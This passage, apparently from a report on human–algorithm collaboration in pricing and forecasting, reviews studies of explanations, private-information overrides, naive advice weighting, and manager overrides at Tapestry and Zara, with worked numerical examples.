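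When people saw explanations and learned the right answers, they and the AI together tended to do better than either did alone (*g* = 0.30, interval −0.18 to 0.48). When people saw explanations without learning the answers, the two together did worse (−0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11). Without explanations, learning the answers made no clear difference. A person who sees both explanations and outcomes can learn which explanations tend to go with mistakes.

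This evidence is only suggestive, because the positive figure is based on 24 results and no study in the collection randomly assigned whether people received the correct answers. Bansal and colleagues gave people the right answer after each review, but explanations still added no benefit beyond a confidence score. Feedback is also least informative when it is noisy or late, as with a markdown whose results depend on the weather and arrive weeks later.

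Laboratory experiments are also criticized for making people complacent. After dozens of similar cases with little at stake, people may stop checking, in which case the experiments would exaggerate how easily professionals accept wrong advice. But the median is only 30 trials, and an analyst with four hundred items has far more opportunity to become careless. If repetition is the problem, overreliance may be worse in the office than in the laboratory.

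Low stakes are a better reason for doubt, because participants in the maze experiment accepted fewer wrong answers when 50 cents was at stake than when 1 cent was. But the medical students in Wuhan were well paid for accuracy, and written reasons still drew them towards wrong advice. People can also learn through repetition. In three studies with records of each trial, Berger, Burton and colleagues found that people learned to follow the AI when it was better than they were, if they had useful signals to learn from. Most of the experiments report only averages over the whole session, so they can't show whether people became more or less careful over time.

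### One minute for each reason

The maze experiments suggest testing a pricing screen by timing how long an analyst takes to check whether a displayed reason is true. An analyst who reviews 400 items in a four-hour afternoon has 36 seconds for each, so a one-minute limit is already generous. The table applies this test to a jacket with a recommended price of $59. Its answers are estimates because nobody has timed pricing staff on these checks.

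| Reason on the screen | Can an analyst verify it in a minute? | What remains unverified |
|---|---|---|
| 140 jackets are left, and the target is 20 | Yes, in the stock records | Whether $59 will sell the other 120 |
| A rival charges $55 | Yes, on the rival's website | Whether shoppers compare the two jackets |
| A similar jacket sold 60 a week at $59 | Mostly, from its photograph and sales record | Whether conditions were the same |
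| High stock lowers the price by $6 | Only that stock is high | The $6 |
| The forecast is 120 sales at $59 | No | The whole demand estimate |
| The model is 85% confident | No, not from a single item | Whether such prices are right 85% of the time |

Drivers and confidence figures do badly because they are facts about the model, unlike stock, rivals' prices and past sales, which the analyst can look up. A retailer could still make the confidence figure easier to check by showing how often past forecasts with the same figure came close to actual sales.

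A minute spent checking the right item costs the company little compared with what it can save. If a price has a 20% chance of being wrong and accepting a wrong one costs $500, a check that always found and fixed the mistake would save $100 on average. But the analyst does not receive the $100 and may reasonably prefer to finish work on time. The company can give analysts more reason to check by crediting them for the errors they catch, or it can shorten the list so that they have time to look.

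The company could run the test by showing analysts forty reasons, twenty of them altered to be false, and giving them one minute for each. If they judge only about half correctly, they are guessing, and that kind of reason won't help them catch mistakes. A good score shows that analysts can check the reasons, but they may still miss a wrong price. Every figure beside the $59 could be true and the price could still be too low if the model lacks a fact such as the rival's closure.

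## Demand forecasts when staff know something the model does not

A fact the model lacks, such as the rival's closure, is the best reason an analyst can have for an override, because better calculation can't make up for a missing input. Forecasters call this kind of private information a broken-leg cue, after a 1954 example from the psychologist Paul Meehl. A statistical model may be good at predicting who goes to the cinema, but anyone who knows that a particular person has a broken leg should ignore its prediction for that person. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* gives supply shortages and planned promotions as business examples.

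A planner's knowledge can improve a forecast only if the model doesn't already include it. A planner who raises a forecast because of a promotion that the model already accounts for counts the promotion twice. Planners therefore need to know whether the model includes a fact before they adjust for it.

### The same weight on every forecast

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, suspected that people do not ask this question case by case. Their hypothesis was that people tend towards *naive advice weighting*, a fixed average of their own forecast and the algorithm's:

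final forecast = w × own forecast + (1 − w) × algorithm's forecast

Here *w* is the weight a person gives their own forecast, so 1 − w is the weight of advice. The rule is naive because *w* stays the same in every case. Subtracting the algorithm's forecast from both sides gives

final forecast − algorithm's forecast = w × (own forecast − algorithm's forecast)

A person who disagrees with the algorithm's forecast always moves it the same fraction of the way toward their own, whatever caused the disagreement. They adjust too little when they know a valuable fact that the algorithm lacked, because they should then move nearly all the way to their own forecast. Without such a fact, the disagreement is mostly their own error, so they should keep the algorithm's forecast, but they still adjust it.

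Suppose a hotel's software recommends $200 for each of two nights. One night has a concert nearby, which the analyst knows about but which is missing from the software's data. The other is an ordinary night, on which the analyst would guess too high.

| | Concert night | Ordinary night |
|---|---|---|
| Model's price | $200 | $200 |
| Analyst's own price | $260 | $230 |
| Right price | $260 | $200 |
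| Final price with w = 0.4 | $224 | $212 |
| Error | $36 too low | $12 too high |

An analyst who adjusted only on the concert night would make no error on either.

A better value of *w* may not be enough for the analyst. To test this, suppose a month has three concert nights and 27 ordinary ones, and that a pricing error costs the hotel the square of the error in dollars, as in the earlier coat example, where a $10 error cost $100.

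| Policy | Loss on concert nights | Loss on ordinary nights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's price every night | $10,800 | $0 | $10,800 |
| Analyst's price every night | $0 | $24,300 | $24,300 |
| w = 0.4 every night | $3,888 | $3,888 | $7,776 |
| w = 0.31 every night, the best constant | $5,176 | $2,301 | $7,477 |
| Analyst's price for concerts, model's price otherwise | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Blending the two prices beats using either alone, which may be why it seems sensible. But finding the best constant weight saves only about $300, because nearly all the avoidable loss comes from using the same weight on both kinds of night. A manager who tells staff to trust the software a little more or less is only changing that weight, *w*.

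In Balakrishnan and colleagues' first experiment, online participants forecast demand for 20 products while they could see an algorithm's forecasts. They tended to give the algorithm's forecasts a constant weight, which raised their forecasting error by 20% to 61%.

People may give their own knowledge even less weight if they consult more than one AI. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants made a first forecast and then saw recommendations from an enterprise AI and a personal AI. Their final forecasts gave an average weight of 0.35 to their own first forecast, 0.37 to the enterprise AI and 0.28 to the personal AI. If both AIs recommended $200 on the concert night, an analyst with these weights would charge $221. These weights are averages, so some participants may have varied theirs from case to case.

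### Telling people which inputs the algorithm uses

In their second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues tested feature transparency, which means showing people which inputs the algorithm uses without necessarily explaining how it uses them. This cut forecasting error by 25% because participants got better at judging when and how far to depart from the algorithm. A third experiment tried to get people to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information. That cut error by 34%.

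Reversing a 20% increase in error takes a 17% cut, and reversing a 61% increase takes a 38% cut. Cuts of 25% and 34% could therefore undo much of the harm from naive weighting, if participants in the later experiments started with errors of about the same size.

Telling people that a model lacks an input doesn't always help. In Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's income experiment, where the model lacked marital status, telling participants made no significant difference. They knew the marital status of every person, so it gave them little help in deciding when to depart from the model. A concert the model doesn't know about is different because it makes the model badly wrong on a few nights and leaves it right on the others.

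Showing people how the model works also doesn't help much if they have nothing to add. In the bike-rental experiment in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, participants learned that the model used the same inputs they had and was off by 80 bikes on average. Every group's own forecasts had a larger average error. The model's average error may not apply exactly to the 20 cases they forecast, but they had no private information that could have justified overriding the model.

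### What the model had and what moved its price

An input list shows whether the model had data on the concert, while a list of drivers shows whether the concert was one of the main influences on the forecast. The two lists look alike, so a retailer might wrongly assume that one can replace the other.

| Shown beside the $200 | What the analyst can conclude about the concert |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The $200 may or may not allow for it |
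| Drivers: Saturday +$25, June +$15, rivals' prices −$10 | It isn't one of the three largest effects |
| Inputs: past occupancy, day, season and rivals' prices as of Monday. Not included: local events | The model had no direct information about it |

Software often shows only the largest drivers, as it did for the job counsellors, so the analyst can't tell from the list whether the model lacked data on events or had the data and gave this concert little weight. The analyst should add the concert's full effect only if the model lacked the data.

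*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) analyzes a related problem in theory, in which software points a person to a few facts about each case but gives no recommendation. The paper distinguishes sophisticated readers, who consider why the software chose those facts, from naive readers, who consider only the facts themselves. A naive analyst who saw the three drivers above would not ask why the concert was missing from the list.

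Drivers have an advantage when the model's data already reflect part of a missing fact's effect. Suppose the concert has led to a rush of early bookings, and the model has used the booking data to raise its price from $200 to $230. An analyst who sees only "not included: local events" might add the full $60 and charge $290. Showing the driver "early bookings +$30" would suggest that half the adjustment is already in the price.

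People can easily miss the overlap between what they know and what an AI's recommendation already reflects. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who combines private information imperfectly with an AI's recommendation. In the model, the benefit of the AI depends partly on how much it adds to what the person already knows. A person who neglects the correlation between the two sources treats them as separate evidence. Radiologists did this in a 2023 working paper by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). They also gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own.

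Listing a model's inputs can also make people use its advice less. In the laboratory experiments in *The risk of algorithm transparency*, participants received identical advice with different amounts of detail about the algorithm behind it. Those who thought the algorithm was too simple used its advice much less, while those who thought it too complex used it about as much as others did. If a hotel lists only four inputs, staff might therefore override the price more often on ordinary nights too, when the $200 is right.

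On this evidence, the input list is better for spotting private information, and drivers are better for judging how much of a fact's effect the price already includes. The comparison is indirect, because the studies of drivers used different tasks and mostly gave people no private information. The list should also give the date of each input. Otherwise, an analyst who sees "rivals' prices" on the list might think the model has accounted for a rival that closed on Monday, when its figures are from Sunday.

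### Asking only for the difference

In the hotel example, the analyst knew the exact price for the concert night. More realistically, an analyst who guesses $30 too high on ordinary nights would do the same on concert nights and charge $290. Using that price instead of the model's $200 would replace an error of $60 with one of $30. But if the analyst estimates only the concert's effect, at $60, adding it to the model's $200 gives $260, the right price.

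Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, compared two ways of asking people for their judgment. A *direct forecast* is a person's estimate of the whole figure. A *private information adjustment* is a person's estimate of how much the figure should change because of what only they know. In both cases, the algorithm uses the answer as an input and makes the final prediction.

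"Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms" compares asking people for their own forecast with asking how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it lacks. The paper proves that asking for the adjustment leads to more accurate predictions when people make random errors. Both questions work equally well for a perfectly consistent forecaster, because the algorithm can learn to correct a person who is always $30 too high. It can't correct someone who is $30 too high one day and $20 too low the next. The advantage of asking for the adjustment grows with people's random errors in using the data that the algorithm also has, because the adjustment leaves those data out. It shrinks as people make more random errors about their private information, which affect both answers. Experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions.

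A retailer could apply the same idea to demand. Analysts are more likely to know that a closure will bring in extra customers than to know what it does to the most profitable price. Take the coat that cost the retailer $110 and had a best price of $210. If an analyst expects the closure to add 40 sales at any price, the forecast rises from 310 minus the price to 350 minus the price, and the best price is

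(350 + 110) ÷ 2 = $230

An analyst who has to enter a price might add $40 or nothing. If the software asks for the expected change in sales instead, it can calculate that the increase should be $20.

### Warnings based on the inputs

A model can also go wrong when an input has a value unlike anything in its training data. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, a follow-up by DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues including Balakrishnan and Tong, participants again adjusted too uniformly. Ideally, they would change the AI's forecast a lot for such outliers and little for ordinary cases. Participants who faced both kinds of case ended up 143% to 176% further from the best possible forecast than those who faced only one.

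The researchers then added a warning when the inputs were unusual and an endorsement when they were ordinary. The warning cut the distance from the best forecast by 35%, the endorsement by 28%, and the two together by 49%. The messages also worked in a test with inputs just outside the range of the training data. Reversing a 143% increase would take a 59% cut, so people who saw both messages probably still adjusted too uniformly.

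This is a more practical warning than the red message in the apartment experiments, because software can compare an item's inputs with its training data without knowing the right price. But it would not help with the concert. If the model has no data on events, every input on the concert night looks ordinary, and the hotel's software would mark the $200 as reliable on one of the few nights when the analyst should reject it. The message could state that the inputs are in their usual range and list the inputs the model lacks, so that the analyst doesn't read it as approval of the price.

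### Overrides with no fact behind them

Some people override a forecast because they overrate what they know. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026) found that people responded too little to an AI's predictions, mainly because they were overconfident about their own information. People also made less effort when the AI was confident. An analyst who sees a confident $200 recommendation may therefore not consider the concert. Time pressure could have a similar effect. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who work with an algorithm, cites a finding that people rely on algorithms more when they have to decide quickly.

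Private information may also be wrong. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* reviews a 2011 forecasting experiment in which participants kept acting on rumors that gave only the direction of a change and were right 62.5% of the time. Business students in a 1998 experiment, however, quickly learned which rumors were false.

Others may override to impress their employer. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) presents a theoretical model of this with two types of worker. High-skill workers forecast better than the algorithm and low-skill workers forecast worse, but the employer can't tell them apart. It would be most efficient if only high-skill workers overrode the algorithm. But then every override would mark a worker as skilled, so low-skill workers would start to override too. In equilibrium, they override at least some of the time, although it makes their forecasts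 worse. If a hotel's managers admire analysts who "know the market", an input list may just give the analysts a better excuse to override.

Company records nevertheless suggest that staff have real private information often enough to matter. The same review describes a 1990 study of five companies in which managers' forecasts explained, on average, 25% of the variation that a statistical model had left unexplained. In a 1988 study, only forecasters who knew the product, not just the industry, were significantly more accurate. At a British healthcare company, managers were good at identifying inaccurate forecasts, but their adjustments were too optimistic overall. At a British pharmaceutical company (2021), large downward adjustments made forecasts more accurate, while upward ones, especially small ones, made them worse.

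Large adjustments also helped more often than small ones at the healthcare company, a pattern that naive weighting would produce. With *w* at 0.4, the hotel analyst makes three adjustments of $24, all in the right direction, and 27 of $12, all harmful. Blocking overrides smaller than $15 would remove half of the $7,776 loss, but the concert nights would still be underpriced by $36.

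## Store allocation at Tapestry with an interpretable and an opaque model

Staff also override software when they have no extra facts but think its method is flawed, which they can judge only if they can follow the method. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, studied this at a large fashion company. Its allocators, who decide how many units of each product go to each store, worked with an interpretable model, simple enough for a person to follow, and an opaque one. When demand seemed highly uncertain, they accepted more recommendations from the opaque model than from the interpretable one, and got better results with them.

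In most laboratory experiments, explanations either raise acceptance or leave it unchanged. The medical students in Wuhan, for example, followed advice more closely when it came with reasons. At Tapestry, however, people overrode the interpretable model more often than the opaque one, and those overrides did not improve the results.

### Two forecasts for the same stores

Brown's MIT Sloan article on the study, *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, identifies the company as Tapestry, the New York group that owns Coach and Kate Spade. Allocators received recommendations from the interpretable model for half of the decisions and from the opaque model for the other half. The models differed in several ways.

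| | Interpretable model | Opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Weighted moving average | Machine learning |
| Sales history | Past 3 weeks | Past 16 weeks |
| Promotions and holidays | Not included | Included |
| Could allocators follow the steps? | Yes | No |

Both models made recommendations that conflicted with the allocators' first judgement. Where the two models performed similarly, overruling the interpretable one led to more frequent stockouts, fewer units sold and lower revenue.

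All three measures get worse when a store receives too little stock, but none directly accounts for the cost of sending too much. An allocator who doubled every shipment would rarely run out of stock and might look successful until the unsold bags had to be marked down. The results are therefore stronger evidence against overrides that reduced shipments than against those that increased them.

### Explaining ordinary variation

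DeStefano and colleagues held 31 interviews with 14 employees (ten decision makers, two managers and two algorithm developers) to find out why allocators preferred the opaque model. They call the first of their two explanations *overconfident troubleshooting*. When the interpretable model made a surprising recommendation, allocators tried to work out how it had gone wrong. They often made up a story linking the model's inputs to its output and overruled the recommendation on that basis, believing they understood the causes of sales better than they did.

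Suppose a store sold 10, 14 and 18 of a handbag over the past three weeks, and the model gives those weeks weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. (Tapestry's actual weights may have been different.) Its forecast for next week is

0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 14 + 0.5 × 18 = 15.2

An allocator can redo this calculation and disagree with the result. One allocator might see sales growing by four a week and send 22 bags. Another might remember a busy Saturday, decide that the 18 was a fluke, and send 12.

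Both stories fit the figures, but chance alone could also explain them. If customers arrive independently and buy 14 bags a week on average, weekly sales typically vary by about 3.7 bags (the square root of 14), so weeks with 10 and 18 sales are ordinary. Under the same assumption, demand will exceed supply about 33% of the time at a store that receives 15 bags for the week, and about 64% of the time at a store that receives 12. The allocator who explained away the 18 and sent 12 bags instead of 15 would have nearly doubled the risk of running out.

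An allocator can't correct the opaque model in this way because its steps aren't visible. They could still reject its number, but they couldn't tell which step was wrong.

In the apartment experiments, people who saw the model's formula were less likely to notice that it had overpriced an apartment with too many bathrooms. At Tapestry, people who could follow the rule seem instead to have noticed faults that weren't there, or to have corrected real ones badly. The apartment participants were mostly lay people who saw the formula for a short session, whereas the allocators knew the products and could think of a reason for almost any number. In both cases, following the model's steps did not help people tell good recommendations from bad ones.

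### Colleagues who had tested the model

The second explanation is *social proofing*. Allocators knew that respected colleagues, who had the same experience and knowledge of the business, had helped to develop and test the opaque model. People who are unsure often follow others who seem to know more. According to Brown, the researchers attribute the higher acceptance to peer involvement combined with a model that allocators could not interrogate.

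The researchers used the interviews to explain a result that had surprised them, so the two explanations are hypotheses that the study did not test. The experiment did not separate the effect of peers from the effect of opacity. That would take four groups, two for each model, one that hears about colleagues' part in the model and one that does not. People also have trouble knowing why they accepted a number, and ten decision makers is a small group to generalize from.

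Peer involvement is a reason to accept a model in general, but it doesn't show whether a particular recommendation is right. If a company advertises it, staff will probably accept more wrong recommendations as well as more right ones, which is worthwhile only if the model is better than the staff. Colleagues' testing is more useful if the company publishes what they found, such as "the model was usually too low for new products", because allocators can then tell which items the finding applies to.

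### Accuracy and missing inputs

The conclusion that overrides caused the worse results with the interpretable model depends on the two models being about equally good. Suppose that, after overrides, stores met 88% of demand with the interpretable model and 92% with the opaque one. If each model alone would have met 93%, overrides reduced the demand met by five points with the interpretable model and by one point with the opaque model. If the models alone would have met 88% and 92%, overrides had no net effect, and the whole gap comes from the opaque model being better.

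DeStefano and colleagues describe the models as performing similarly, which supports the first reading. But this holds only if the difference in performance is much smaller than the gap in results, and a company can't directly observe how a recommendation would have performed when staff sent a different quantity. If a store received 12 bags and sold all of them, nobody knows whether it would have sold 15.

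The opaque model may also have done better in some weeks because it accounted for promotions and holidays, which the moving average did not. An allocator who knew that a promotion would start on Friday was right to override the moving average, but had much less reason to override the opaque model. Some of the difference in acceptance could therefore reflect good judgement about what information each model lacked.

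If the models really were equally accurate, this makes the harm from overrides more striking, because the allocators' mistakes must have outweighed whatever they gained from knowing about promotions. It also means that the experiment compared two different models, rather than one model with its workings shown or hidden. To avoid this problem, the apartment researchers kept the model's prices the same on every screen.

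### Why an unexplained disagreement can persuade

The theoretical paper *Attribution and Persuasion* (2024) offers an account that doesn't require anyone to be overconfident. A person who disagrees with an AI may suspect that it has taken account of something they overlooked, which the paper calls an attention difference. Or both may have considered the same thing and interpreted it differently, which is a comprehension difference. An attention difference is more persuasive because it suggests that the person is missing information. When the AI is opaque, the person can't tell which kind of difference caused the disagreement, so they give the AI some credit for having noticed something they missed. An interpretable AI can show them which kind it is.

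This fits the allocators well. An allocator who knows that the moving average used only the same three weeks of sales can attribute a disagreement to its crude method, but might reasonably think the opaque model had detected a holiday effect. The paper cites Tapestry as broadly consistent with its prediction, along with a 2024 medical study by Clement and colleagues that found higher adherence to recommendations on anti-rejection drugs when the individual recommendations came without explanations.

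The theory and the field study differ on how opacity affects the quality of decisions. In the theory, hiding the AI's reasons typically makes decisions less accurate if the person and the AI's designer want the same thing, because a person who reasons well can't do worse with more information. When an opaque AI agrees with her, for example, she doesn't see its reasons, which might have changed her mind. At Tapestry, allocators did better without seeing the model's reasons. Overconfidence could explain the difference, since people who overrate their own reading of the evidence can do worse when they see it. If the opaque model was more accurate, that could also explain the difference.

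### The same advice with the method revealed

Lehmann and colleagues (2022) avoided the problem of comparing two products in the laboratory experiments reported in *The risk of algorithm transparency* by keeping the advice identical. People used the advice less if they thought the algorithm behind it was too simple, but apparent complexity did not put them off. A professional might find a three-week moving average too simple, and the allocators' willingness to follow a model they couldn't understand matches the finding on complexity.

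So the Tapestry pattern can occur without any difference in accuracy, although that doesn't prove that simplicity put the allocators off. The participants also formed their own opinions of the algorithm, and those who called it too simple may have been more skeptical of advice to begin with.

A retailer that uses a plain rule, such as cutting the price by 20% when stock exceeds ten weeks of sales, might answer the objection that the rule is too simple by showing how it performed against a more complicated model on last season's items. If the two did about equally well, simplicity is no longer a reason to override the rule. Neither study tested this approach.

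### Explanations that nurses liked

In a third result, from a recent study of hospital staffing, explanations changed neither acceptance nor confidence. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested a prototype on 12 ward managers or deputies and four nurses. The software proposed changes to a shift plan, such as giving a nurse the day off when it predicted overstaffing. Each participant judged six proposals with a short explanation and six without.

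| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals accepted, out of 6 | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence in decisions (1 to 7) | 5.69 | 5.75 |
| Share of viewing time on proposals and explanations | 18.7% | 23.8% |
| Share of viewing time on the shift plan | 73.2% | 65.3% |

The differences in acceptance (*p* = 0.729) and confidence (*p* = 0.890) were not significant, but participants mostly welcomed the explanations. Of the 49 interview comments about the explanations, 32 were positive and four negative. Five participants said they were more willing to act on the advice, while three had not noticed the explanations.

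The figures for viewing time come from eye-tracking glasses. Because participants spent a larger share of their time on the proposals and a smaller share on the plan, the researchers suggest that explanations replaced checking and served as reassurance instead of evidence. That is plausible but not established, since adding text to one part of a screen will almost always draw a larger share of attention there, and the absolute time spent on the plan did not reliably change. The study also did not record whether the accepted proposals were good, so it can't show whether less checking did any harm. With 16 participants, it could also have missed a modest change in acceptance.

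The planners could find little to troubleshoot in the explanations, which gave only the goal of a change, such as "reduction of overstaffing". Many other changes to the same shift would have served that goal, and few planners would dispute it. Tapestry's allocators, by contrast, could see how the model had reached its number. The planners' overrides probably rested on things outside the explanation, such as colleagues' wishes, which several planners said a person had to consider.

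The same study tested 95% ranges around forecasts of staff absences and patients' care needs. On average, participants found 94% of the days that needed action but only 41% of the days on which the demand forecast was most certain. Many looked for the peak or trough of the shaded band instead of its width, even though a note on the screen explained how to read it. Participants' confidence fell from 5.00 to 3.94 out of 7 when the ranges appeared (*p* = 0.006), although they read the forecasts themselves about as well with the ranges as without them. One participant asked what to do with the uncertainty. A range around a price could have the same effect on an analyst who has no rule for acting on it.

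### From quantities to prices

Stock allocation and pricing both start from a demand forecast, which an experienced employee can usually find a reason to doubt. Pricing rules can be as easy to follow as a moving average, so pricing analysts seem likely to troubleshoot them in the same way. But allocators get better feedback. If a store receives 20 bags and sells 14, the company knows that 15 would also have been enough, and an allocator who insisted on 20 can see the mistake. If a coat sells 14 units at $59, nobody learns how many it would have sold at $65, so a pricing analyst could hold a wrong theory about shoppers for years.

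The direction of the advice may also matter more for prices than for stock allocation. In an experiment with fictitious rental properties, described in Smith School of Business' *Explaining Away AI Insights*, people were significantly less likely to accept advice to lower their initial rent than advice to raise it. The article attributes this to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. However, the people told to lower the rent already had a high probability of finding a tenant, so they had another reason to question the advice. If loss aversion does play a part, markdown software, which nearly always recommends charging less, will meet more resistance than software that allocates stock.

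Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues studied price overrides directly in two field experiments at a company where managers monitor an algorithm's prices and can change them. They found that the managers' changes can reduce profit, especially changes predicted in advance to be poor. Because the quality of the changes varied widely, Oracle's projections may still help to rank overrides, even though its Recalculate button makes almost every override look worse than the recommendation. A company could send the worst-ranked overrides to a second person and approve the rest. Some of those sent for review would reflect information missing from the model, such as a rival's closure, so analysts would need a way to explain this to the reviewer.

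## Markdown price recommendations at Zara

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, used the fashion retailer Zara's detailed records of managers overriding recommended prices to study seven clearance sales between winter 2010 and winter 2013. They examined when managers overrode the recommendations and whether two changes to the screen reduced overrides.

### The rule that the software replaced

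Zara holds a clearance sale of 10 to 12 weeks at the end of each season. In each country, one manager with a small committee decides every week which prices to cut. Prices can't go up during the sale. Similar items that had the same price during the season form a price category, and the manager sets one price for each category. If a cut brings two categories to the same price, they must share a price for the rest of the sale.

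Before Zara had the software, managers worked from a weekly report on stock and sales. Its main figures included how long the remaining stock would take to sell at the current rate. Managers usually cut a price if the stock would outlast the sale. They also cut prices to merge two categories, which left them with fewer decisions the following week.

Clearing the stock doesn't always bring in the most money. Suppose a shop has 100 jackets left four weeks before the sale ends and sells 20 a week at €30. The stock would last five weeks, so under the old rule the shop would cut the price. If it sold all 100 at €22, it would take in €2,200, which is €200 less than it would make by selling 80 at €30.

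The software forecasts demand and looks for the prices that will bring in the most revenue over the rest of the sale. In a pilot in two countries in summer 2008, it raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Zara then introduced it country by country but left the final decision to the managers. Their pay depended on revenue, so the company expected them to follow the recommendations voluntarily.

### Cuts that the software had not recommended

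The table shows what managers did in winter 2010, before Zara changed the screen. In franchise countries, another company ran the stores and set the prices, and was free to ignore the software.

| | Followed the recommendation | Set a lower price | Set a higher price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries with Zara's own stores (34) | 61.0% | 22.6% | 16.4% |
| Franchise countries (22) | 46.4% | 38.5% | 15.1% |

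Most overrides were deeper cuts than the software recommended, especially in franchise countries, where they made up 72% of overrides. Managers often cut prices that the software had recommended leaving unchanged. The median recommended markdown for the week was zero, and the median markdown that managers chose was 19.9%.

Managers could already see how much revenue the software expected at its recommended price, and it recalculated the forecast when they entered a different one, much like the Recalculate button in Oracle's software. Seeing these forecasts was evidently not enough to persuade them.

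Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca attribute the overrides to *status quo bias*, a preference for the familiar. Managers kept using the old rule, which focused them on stock and sales speed instead of revenue. The new screen encouraged this because Zara had modeled it on the old report and kept the stock figures prominent.

### Whether to override, and by how much

After seeing a recommendation, a manager decides whether to override it and, if so, how far to move the price. The researchers used a Heckman model to estimate these two decisions in turn. The first step estimates the probability of an override from the expected life of the stock and the number of price categories, controlling for differences between weeks, product groups and countries.

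The second step estimates the size of the override, with a correction based on how likely each override was, because the overridden prices aren't a random sample. If a manager overrides a price when the recorded data gave little reason to, something missing from the data probably prompted it, and that may also have made the change larger.

| Effect on overrides | Own stores | Franchises |
|---|---|---|
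| Average chance of an override | 39.0% | 53.6% |
| Each extra week of stock | +0.9 points | +1.0 point |
| Each extra price category | +2.6 points | −1.5 points |
| Average gap from the recommended price | 11.6% | 17.2% |
| Each extra week of stock | +1.3 points | +0.9 points |
| Each extra price category | +2.6 points | No clear effect |

The results for stock fit the old rule, but the effects are small. Ten extra weeks of stock would raise the chance of an override by only about nine or ten percentage points, so most overrides must have had other causes. Part of the pattern could also arise without any bias. When an item sells quickly, the manager's price and the recommended price can easily match because both stay unchanged, whereas with a slow seller there is more room for them to differ. Zara's records don't show what price the manager had in mind before seeing the recommendation. Caro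 and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca acknowledge that data of this kind can't prove which bias caused the overrides.

When they had more prices to set, managers of Zara's own stores overrode the recommendations more often and, as under the old rule, tended to merge categories. Franchise managers overrode them slightly less often, perhaps because they were glad to leave a harder problem to the software. The researchers suggest that the managers of Zara's own stores, who all worked at headquarters in Spain, may have felt they had to prove themselves in front of colleagues, but did not test this.

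The correction in the second step is somewhat fragile because both steps use the same variables, but Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca's *E-Companion to Believing in Analytics* reports that simpler regressions without the correction gave similar results.

### A revenue figure and something to compare it with

In summer 2011, Zara began showing managers on screen, for each product group, the clearance revenue to date as a percentage of what the initial stock would have brought in at full price. The software was already maximizing this figure, so managers could now see how well they were doing at the same task. The display had no clear effect on how often they followed the recommendations.

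A year later, Zara put the manager's result from the same week of the previous year next to the figure. A manager can't easily tell whether 38 is good, but can easily see that it is a poor start when last year's result was 42.

The researchers estimated the effects by comparing the change in franchise countries with the change in countries where Zara owned the stores. Managers of Zara's own stores had asked for the new displays and helped design them, but franchise managers were not involved. After the second change, franchise managers followed the recommendations about 9.5 percentage points more often, compared with a rate of 46.4% in winter 2010.

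The gain was largest among franchise managers who had followed the software least. Those in the lowest quarter followed it 15.3 points more often, and those in the next quarter 5.5 points more often. Adherence did not change among managers in the third quarter and fell by 4.7 points among those in the top quarter.

Some of this pattern would probably have appeared without a new display. A manager whose adherence is unusually low or high in one period will tend to move back toward their usual level in the next. After the first display change, which had no clear average effect, adherence in the top quarter of franchise managers fell by 16 points. These chance swings can't account for the average rise of 9.5 points, but they may exaggerate the difference between the quarters of managers.

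The average effect is also uncertain, since Zara introduced each display everywhere at once. As a second method, the researchers compared each franchise country with a weighted mix of own-store countries chosen to resemble it. They found an effect of only 3.9 points, although the match was poor because franchise managers had started so far below the others. But franchise adherence had been flat before the reference point appeared and then rose suddenly, so it is unlikely that franchise managers were just catching up gradually.

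It isn't clear why the comparison worked. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca argue that it made the revenue figure easy to interpret, which drew attention away from stock. They reject the idea that any new display would have reminded managers to use the software, because the first display had no such effect. But the comparison was with the manager's own previous year, so it gave no direct evidence that the software's prices earned more than the manager's.

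### Fewer overrides or better ones

Managers can follow the software more often without getting better at choosing which recommendations to reject, as with display A in the earlier example. Zara's clearance revenue improved between winter 2010 and winter 2013, but this doesn't show whether its managers got better at choosing, because fewer overrides, better overrides, or changes in clothes and customers over those three years could each have raised revenue.

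The companion paper shows that after the second display change, franchise managers became about 21 points less likely to cut a price that the software had recommended leaving alone. Because clearance prices can't rise, a cut is the only way to override such a recommendation. In winter 2010, the median recommended markdown was zero, so at least half of all recommendations were to leave the price alone. If the same share applied to franchises in 2012, the drop in these cuts would by itself have raised adherence by more than 10 points, enough to account for the entire gain. Managers seem to have followed recommendations to cut prices no more often than before.

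So franchise managers gave up one kind of override, the habitual cut. This was probably profitable on average, given how well the software did in the pilot. But a revenue figure for a whole product group doesn't show which jacket should be marked down, and managers may have stopped making some cuts that were right. Zara could have tested whether managers became better at choosing overrides by replacing a small random share of them with the software's price and comparing the revenue. Managers would have improved if their overrides earned more, relative to the software's prices, after the display change than before it.

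### A running tally of earnings

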